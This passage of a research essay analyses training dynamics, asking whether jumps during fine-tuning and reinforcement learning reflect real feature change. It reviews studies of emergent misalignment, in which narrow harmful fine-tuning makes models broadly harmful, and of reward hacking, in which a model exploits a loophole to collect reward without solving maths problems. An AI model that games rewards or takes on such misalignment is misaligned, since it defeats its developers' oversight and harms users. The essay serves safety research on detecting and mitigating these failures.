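A lazy run learns strong modes faster than weak ones, so a behaviour that depends on a weak mode appears late. The loss curve is still convex, but a logarithmic time axis can hide this. Even exp(−t) looks like a plateau followed by a drop on such an axis, because it falls only 10% by t = 0.1 and nearly all the rest of the way by t = 10. When modes decay at rates a thousandfold apart, the loss looks like a staircase.

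Learning in sequence can also change which examples help each other. Lee and colleagues trained a linear network with two weight matrices on a small hierarchy of living things. It learned to separate animals from plants before it separated mammals from birds. Training on "dog" helped with "sparrow" early on and hurt later. A fixed kernel can produce the same reversal, because the influence on the loss also depends on the model's errors, which change during training. Suppose the kernel value between the two animals is positive. While the model still underestimates how likely both are to move, a step on one helps the other. Once only their differences remain to be learned, teaching the model that dogs have fur also raises its estimate that sparrows do.

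**Late movement on test data.** An exactly lazy model can show a sigmoidal curve on a held-out example, because the convexity argument applies only to the training loss. Suppose two training modes with eigenvalues 1 and 2 push the output at a new input in opposite directions, so that the output at time t is 2(1 − e⁻ᵗ) − (1 − e⁻²ᵗ). This equals (1 − e⁻ᵗ)², which starts flat, rises fastest at t ≈ 0.69 and approaches 1.

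Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found a longer delay in a linear model that learns from random inputs. The training loss weights each mode in proportion to its eigenvalue, while the test loss weights all modes equally, so error in modes with small eigenvalues barely affects the training loss but counts fully in the test loss. Their approximate formula for the delay between good training accuracy and good test accuracy gives 0.41/η at ten examples per input dimension and 564/η at about 1.1 examples per dimension. Both losses fall smoothly throughout.

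A much longer delay can come from weight decay, which shrinks the weights. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that a linear model on any fixed set of features can fit its training data early, generalise badly for an arbitrarily long time and then generalise well. The random starting weights include components in directions that the training data doesn't constrain, and only weight decay removes them. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay strength of 0.001, halving such a component takes about 69,000 steps. In fine-tuning, the weight change starts at zero, so there is no random component for a penalty that pulls towards θ0 to remove. Ordinary weight decay would instead slowly erode the pretrained weights in the directions that the training data doesn't constrain.

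Levi and colleagues call the late jump in test accuracy an artefact of the accuracy measure. They count their model as correct on an example if its squared error is below a fixed threshold. Accuracy is 8% when the average loss is 100 times the threshold and 95% when the loss is a quarter of the threshold, but nothing special happens to the model in between.

Long outputs make such thresholds sharper. Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right independently. If the error rate per token halves at regular intervals, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, the success rate goes from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%, which looks like the sudden arrival of a skill. The success rate rises fastest when the error rate per token is 5%. Plotting the average log-probability of the correct tokens avoids this apparent jump.

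Many runs start with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero. If it rises linearly over 100 steps to a value where ηλ = 0.05 for the main mode, the loss falls by only 5% in the first ten steps and falls fastest around step 32. Plotting the loss against the sum of the learning rates so far rather than the step number removes this slow start if the steps are small.

Adam is harder to correct for. Early in training it resembles SignGD, which keeps a linear model's loss curve convex when the steps are tiny, because the curve's second derivative, sign(∇L)ᵀH sign(∇L), is never negative. But Adam also divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients, which at its usual setting covers about 1,000 steps. Suppose a weight's gradient is ten times its normal size on the first step and normal afterwards. Its updates are then about half their normal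 size after 30 steps, 72% after 100 and nearly normal after 1,000. Training can therefore speed up only because the first gradient counts for less in the average.

The logged training loss can also drop abruptly at the end of each pass over the data. Suppose the examples have unrelated gradients and each step halves the error on one of them. Every example in the first pass is new to the model, so the logged squared loss stays at its starting level. It drops to a quarter of that level when the second pass begins and to a sixteenth in the third, while the average loss over the whole dataset falls steadily throughout.

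Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which is neither convex nor concave in the logits. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability p, its logit is exactly linear in the weights and the squared length of the gradient is 1. Reinforcement learning then takes 108 units of time to raise p from 0.01 to 0.5, and halfway through that time p has reached only 0.02. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes just 13 more units. Supervised training on the same answer raises p from 0.01 to 0.5 in 5.6 units, and its loss falls fastest at the start. A sudden rise in reward is therefore compatible with the lazy behaviour that Nguyen and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning.

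### Smooth curves in a run that isn't lazy

A run can also leave the kernel regime without any plateau. In f = ab, the loss falls at an increasing rate only while the output is below a third of its target. If the output starts at 0.4 and the target is 1, the loss curve is therefore convex throughout, but the kernel grows 2.5 times and the linearised model accounts for only 77% of the change in output. A pretrained model that already does part of a task may resemble this run.

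Averaging can hide stages as well. In the networks of Saxe and colleagues, each mode goes through its transition at its own time. If a task has hundreds of modes of different strengths, their sigmoidal learning curves overlap and the total loss falls gradually, even though the kernel changes completely along each mode.

A jump in the training curve can be stronger evidence about whether a run is lazy than a smooth curve. If the average loss over a fixed training set falls faster and faster under plain gradient descent with small constant steps and a convex loss, the run is not lazy. Few fine-tuning runs meet all these conditions, so in an ordinary run neither a jump nor a smooth curve shows whether training is lazy. Finding out requires measuring the linearisation gap or the kernel at checkpoints before and after the suspected transition.

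## Have sudden transitions been seen in fine-tuning?

Researchers have reported sudden changes during fine-tuning on narrow harmful data and during reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. A lazy model can show a jump if the measure of behaviour has a threshold, and a low-rank adapter can show one because its two factors are multiplied together. If neither accounts for the jump, the base network's features have probably changed. The studies do not report the linearisation gap or the kernel before and after the jumps, so for now we can only ask whether a simpler explanation would be enough.

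### A turn in a rank-1 adapter

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues (2025) first observed it in GPT-4o, which gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after they trained it to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, and misalignment rose on all six of their tests.

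The strongest claim of a transition comes from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), which produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), who tried to reproduce the result in *An Emergent Mirage*, report that Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime, accompanied by a change in the adapter's direction.

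A rank-1 adapter has only one input direction and one output direction, so it is easy to see when either turns. The test takes the adapter's vector at a given step and computes the cosine between its displacements to where it was five steps earlier and where it is five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it reverses. If each displacement has a steady part of length μ and a random part of length σ, the expected value is about −μ²/(μ² + σ²). A spike can therefore mean that the vector turned, or only that its steady movement slowed down, leaving mostly noise.

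Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, on risky financial advice. They used two kinds of adapter:

- a single rank-1 adapter with α = 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵;
- rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices, with α = 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

They saved a checkpoint every five steps. To measure behaviour, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

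The rank-1 adapter's cosine spiked at around step 200, but Rao and colleagues found no link between the spike and the rate of misaligned answers. The spike also did not come back when they later trained on the risky data again. They conclude that no reproducible change in the adapter consistently predicts when misalignment begins.

This is weaker evidence against Turner and colleagues than it sounds. Rao and colleagues compare the spike in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 run. If s is α divided by the rank, s is 256 in the rank-1 run and 2 in the rank-32 run. With random starting entries of the same size, the rank-1 adapter's initial kernel is about 500 times as large for each adapted matrix, so there is no reason to expect the two runs to change at the same step. Rao and colleagues also measured behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint. If those are the checkpoints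 saved every five steps, they have one reading per 125 steps, or about six in a phase of 700 steps, which is too few to date a transition.

#### A linear network can produce the same turn

Even if the adapter changes direction at the same time as the behaviour changes, the base network's features need not have changed. Suppose the network is exactly linear in its weights, and the weight change it needs has two perpendicular parts, with strengths 3 and 1. A rank-1 adapter starts with b at zero and a random a, which overlaps by 0.01 with the strong part and by 0.1 with the weak one. While the error is still large, each component of b grows as cᵢ sinh(σᵢt), where cᵢ is the starting overlap and σᵢ the strength.

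| Time | Angle between b and the strong direction | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73° | 0 |
| 1 | 50° | 1% |
| 1.5 | 25° | about 12% |
| 2 | 10° | most of the strong part learned |

The adapter starts in nearly the wrong direction, turns while the loss hardly changes, and then learns quickly. Full fine-tuning of the same network would have no plateau. A rank-1 adapter should therefore show a plateau, a rotation and a jump, because it is the product of two trained factors. The turn in this example is gradual, though. It would show up as a clear spike only if most of it happened within about ten steps, and whether it does depends on the learning rate.

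Another test is to multiply s by a constant after training and check whether an early checkpoint then gives harmful answers. If it does, the adapter had already learned the harmful direction by that checkpoint but was still too small to cross the judge's threshold. Rao and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Training back and forth

Rao and colleagues also trained in cycles, either on risky, safe and then risky advice, or on safe, risky and then safe advice. A model shows hysteresis if its response to the same data depends on its earlier training. A lazy model should show little hysteresis, because with a fixed kernel it learns each mode at the same rate every time. The one-weight adapter shows none, because a² − b² stays constant during training, so when its output returns to its starting value, both factors return to theirs.

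Rao and colleagues' runs at first appeared to show strong hysteresis. Misalignment rose as soon as training on risky advice began, collapsed after only 40 safe examples, and did not return after a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice.

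The apparent resistance was thus largely an effect of the data. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment exists but is more brittle than earlier work implied. The adapter's direction also oscillated more strongly in later phases, in both adapter settings and regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This difference is harder to interpret because the cosine measure is sensitive to noise, which may account for part of it.

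### Misalignment that arrives late

Schreiber and Goldstein studied when misalignment appears during fine-tuning in 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained rank-32 adapters on 5,400 examples of insecure code for one pass over the data, about 40 steps, and trained a second copy of each model on secure code. At each checkpoint, the models completed each of 240 neutral sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The last safe step is the latest checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code did not score significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code.

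Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. The table lists all the runs in which misalignment appeared.

| Model | Seed | Last safe step, of 40 | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |
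| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |

In the run with DeepSeek-V3.1 and seed 100, the difference in alignment stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute misalignment to overtraining, which developers can avoid by stopping early.

The delay is probably real rather than a product of the significance test. If individual scores vary by about 3 points, a difference of roughly 0.3 is significant with 720 completions per model. The difference was 3.06 by the end of this run, so a steady rise would have reached 0.6 by step 8, which would have been significant.

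However, a score can rise late even when the network changes steadily. Suppose the probability of harmful completions starts at 0.25%, and each step adds 0.3 to the log-odds. The probability is then 2.7% after 8 steps and 23% after 16, so the measured behaviour stays near zero and then rises quickly, even though the log-odds grow at a constant rate. A lazy model can also learn the coding task through strong modes and change its answers to unrelated questions through weak ones, which would explain why it learns the task first. Distinguishing these explanations from a change in features would require the log-probabilities of fixed harmful completions at every checkpoint, and preferably more than the eight to ten checkpoints in these runs.

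The successful mitigations are as consistent with lazy training as with any other account. For GPT-4o, where no checkpoints were available, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. With small steps, this is roughly equivalent to stopping a normal run after 3% of its steps. Misalignment was harder to separate from the task with medical training data. This would be expected under a fixed kernel if medical questions share more gradient directions with the test prompts than code does.

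#### A smooth relation between loss and misalignment

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found little sign of separate stages. They fine-tuned adapters on two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and on Phi-4, using narrow datasets that included insecure code, financial advice and car maintenance. In most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell.

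A linear model moving in a fixed direction would show the same relation. When the classification loss L is small, the right answer's margin is about log(1/L). If the weights keep moving in one direction, the log-odds of a harmful answer to an unrelated question change in proportion to that margin, and so to log(1/L). The match is only rough, because the loss on real text does not approach zero. Many non-linear models would also give a similar curve. And because the curve relates misalignment to loss rather than to time, it would still be smooth if both jumped at the same step.

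Zhang and colleagues then tried to push one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on risky financial advice, into a different solution by varying the learning-rate schedule, including schedules that repeatedly lower and raise the rate. They looked for a run with a lower training loss than another but better alignment. The largest such difference shrank as they sampled more answers, so it was mostly noise. The runs may have ended in one basin or in several that behave alike.

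They also checked whether the model before fine-tuning determines which questions will get misaligned answers afterward. Its activations on the test prompts predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions after fine-tuning. Some predictability is expected in a lazy run, because the initial kernel fixes how the training data changes the answer to each question, and inner products of activations are one part of that kernel. But this test used activations, not gradients, and left at least half of the variation unexplained.

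#### How much of the change is misalignment?

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measure how much of the change in a model's outputs different behaviours explain. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, in this work, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift and degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. If so, a jump in the outputs as a whole is weak evidence of when a model becomes misaligned, because almost all of the jump could be a change of style.

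*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) looks for transitions by comparing whole output distributions, which avoids having to choose a behaviour in advance. It compares the distributions at neighbouring settings using f-divergences, a family of statistical distances that includes the KL divergence. The outputs change fastest where this distance peaks.

A lazy run can still produce a peak in the KL divergence between checkpoints. For a choice between two answers, if the logit moves by a small amount δ between two checkpoints, the divergence is about ½p(1 − p)δ², where p is the probability of one answer. For the same δ, this is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01. If the logit moves at constant speed, the divergence therefore peaks when p passes one half. Measuring distances between logits would remove this effect.

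Removing data is a more causal test. Lee and colleagues trained a small two-matrix network and removed particular examples only during short windows of training. The loss changed most when the window fell at the stage where their influence measure peaked for those examples. If a fine-tuning run has a transition at step 200, removing the relevant data around that step should also matter more than removing the same amount at other times. In a lazy run with a fixed learning rate, no window in the middle of training should stand out this way. Measuring influence alone would not distinguish the two cases, because influence can also change under a fixed kernel.

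### Long plateaus under pass-or-fail rewards

The sharpest jumps in post-training come from reinforcement learning. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an invented programming puzzle based on an old Flash game, with a program syntax that could not have appeared in its pretraining data. Before this training, the model solved none of the problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

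The model learned nothing from a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, because it never wrote one that did. Sun and colleagues therefore began with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with the full-pass rate still below 1%. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. In another experiment, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the model could already solve a few problems, and with the pass-or-fail reward alone its full-pass rate jumped to 70% at around step 200.

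A plateau of this kind is compatible with lazy training, because a pass-or-fail reward gives almost no gradient while successes are rare. If the logit is linear in the weights, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 50% takes nearly 80 times as long as raising it from 50% to 90%. If the first rise took 450 steps, the second would take about six. Each training step in the puzzle experiment used 768 attempts, so at a success rate of 0.1% a step would average fewer than one success.

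When Sun and colleagues stored successful attempts and reused them in later steps, the jump came earlier. This also fits the explanation above, since reuse gives the model more successes to learn from when reward signal is scarce.

It is less clear whether the pretrained features were enough to solve the puzzle. Training on a related family of puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for the target family, but training on an equally hard family about comparing numbers did not. Warm-up also failed on one harder family. A fixed kernel could explain this if only some tasks share gradient directions, but the outcome of a run that learned new features might also depend on which tasks came before. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the model linearised at θ0 also solves the puzzles when given the final weights, which would be the most relevant check.

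#### How easy problems unlock harder ones

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain when such training is smooth and when it has plateaus. They study a one-layer transformer that must carry out L operations in the right order and receives a reward only if the final result is correct. Its feed-forward layer already performs each operation perfectly and stays frozen, so training changes only the attention matrix, which has to learn which operation comes next.

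They prove that policy-gradient training learns short problems, but that beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. Training on a mixture of lengths solves this, because progress on short problems makes slightly longer ones learnable. If each length is only a constant factor longer than the last, learning proceeds smoothly. If the next length is far longer, progress stops for a long time and then jumps. In their experiments on multi-digit multiplication, training with many intermediate sizes gave steady progress, while training with a few widely spaced sizes gave either long plateaus followed by late jumps or no progress.

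To see why, suppose a single shared logit sets the probability p that the model gets each operation right, so it solves a problem of length L with probability p^L. The gradient of the reward with respect to that logit is L·p^L·(1 − p).

| Length of the problem | Gradient at p = 0.5 | Gradient at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.00000001 | 0.13 |

At p = 0.5, only the short problems provide a useful gradient. Once training on them has raised p to 0.9, the gradient from problems of length 30 is ten million times larger than before. This calculation does not require the logit to be non-linear in the weights, so a lazy model could learn in the same stages. The transformer in the theory is not linear, since its attention weights depend on the trained matrix through a softmax. It also starts from a near-random policy, though with the skill for single operations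 built in, so it models how skills combine better than it models how a pretrained network changes.

Huang and colleagues also prove that supervised fine-tuning can learn beyond the critical length, because it gives feedback on every operation. A lack of jumps in supervised training could therefore be due to this denser feedback rather than a difference in how much the features change.

### Reinforcement learning without a jump

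Many reinforcement-learning runs change steadily. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tracked how the weights changed in models with 7 to 32 billion weights. For each matrix, they took the strongest singular direction of the change from the starting weights. Adding only this direction to the starting weights, after rescaling it to the size of the full change, recovered on average 99% of the performance on reasoning tasks.

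They report that this direction evolves almost linearly during training, with an average R² of 0.914. The figure needs some caution because the fit they describe predicts accuracy across checkpoints from the thousands of entries in a singular vector. A run usually has far fewer checkpoints than that, so a good fit is easy to get. Their forecasts are better evidence. From an early stretch of training, they predicted later values of the direction with an average error below 5%. Extrapolating the whole update kept over 96% of the final reasoning performance while cutting training by a factor of up to 2.5.

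A sudden turn halfway through would have made these forecasts inaccurate, so the runs probably had none. They still may not have been lazy, because weights can move in a straight line while the gradients along the line change. The weights moved one to two orders of magnitude less than in supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs), which is some evidence that the runs were lazy. Neither of those methods showed the same predictability, but their weights may still have changed smoothly along many directions at once.

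The main direction of the weight change shifts more during training in runs that learn to cheat. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model collect reward without solving them. The similarity between the strongest direction of the weight change at step 20 and at step 80 was about 0.8 in a clean run. It was about 0.2 lower in the run that exploited the loophole, where some layers fell below 0.1.

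Two checkpoints cannot show whether the direction turned suddenly or gradually. A turn also doesn't imply that the features changed. In a linear model, the weight change first follows the strong modes and later the weak ones, so its main direction can rotate even though the kernel is fixed. The direction can also rotate because the model generates its own training data, and that data changes when the model discovers the loophole.

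Deng and colleagues also tested whether the direction has a causal effect. They trained briefly on clean data, then restricted later updates to the main directions of that training. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a loophole reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps, and its true performance fell to zero after two passes over the data. With updates restricted to one direction, the model did not reach that loophole reward within 400 steps, and its true performance stayed above 0.51. Exploiting the loophole therefore seems to require weight directions that clean training does not use. Those directions could already exist as features in the pretrained model.

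Clearer stages appear when an agent learns from scratch. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese on a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. Early in training, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) fell sharply while the estimated local learning coefficient rose.

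These stages show that reinforcement learning can replace a simple strategy with a more complex one in steps, but this may not happen in a language model, which starts with features from pretraining. The learning coefficient is harder to interpret in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, because the reward of a linear policy is not a squared loss and the reward's curvature depends on the action probabilities. If a language model's coefficient rose in steps during reinforcement learning, we would therefore need to compare it with that of a linearised policy trained on the same reward.
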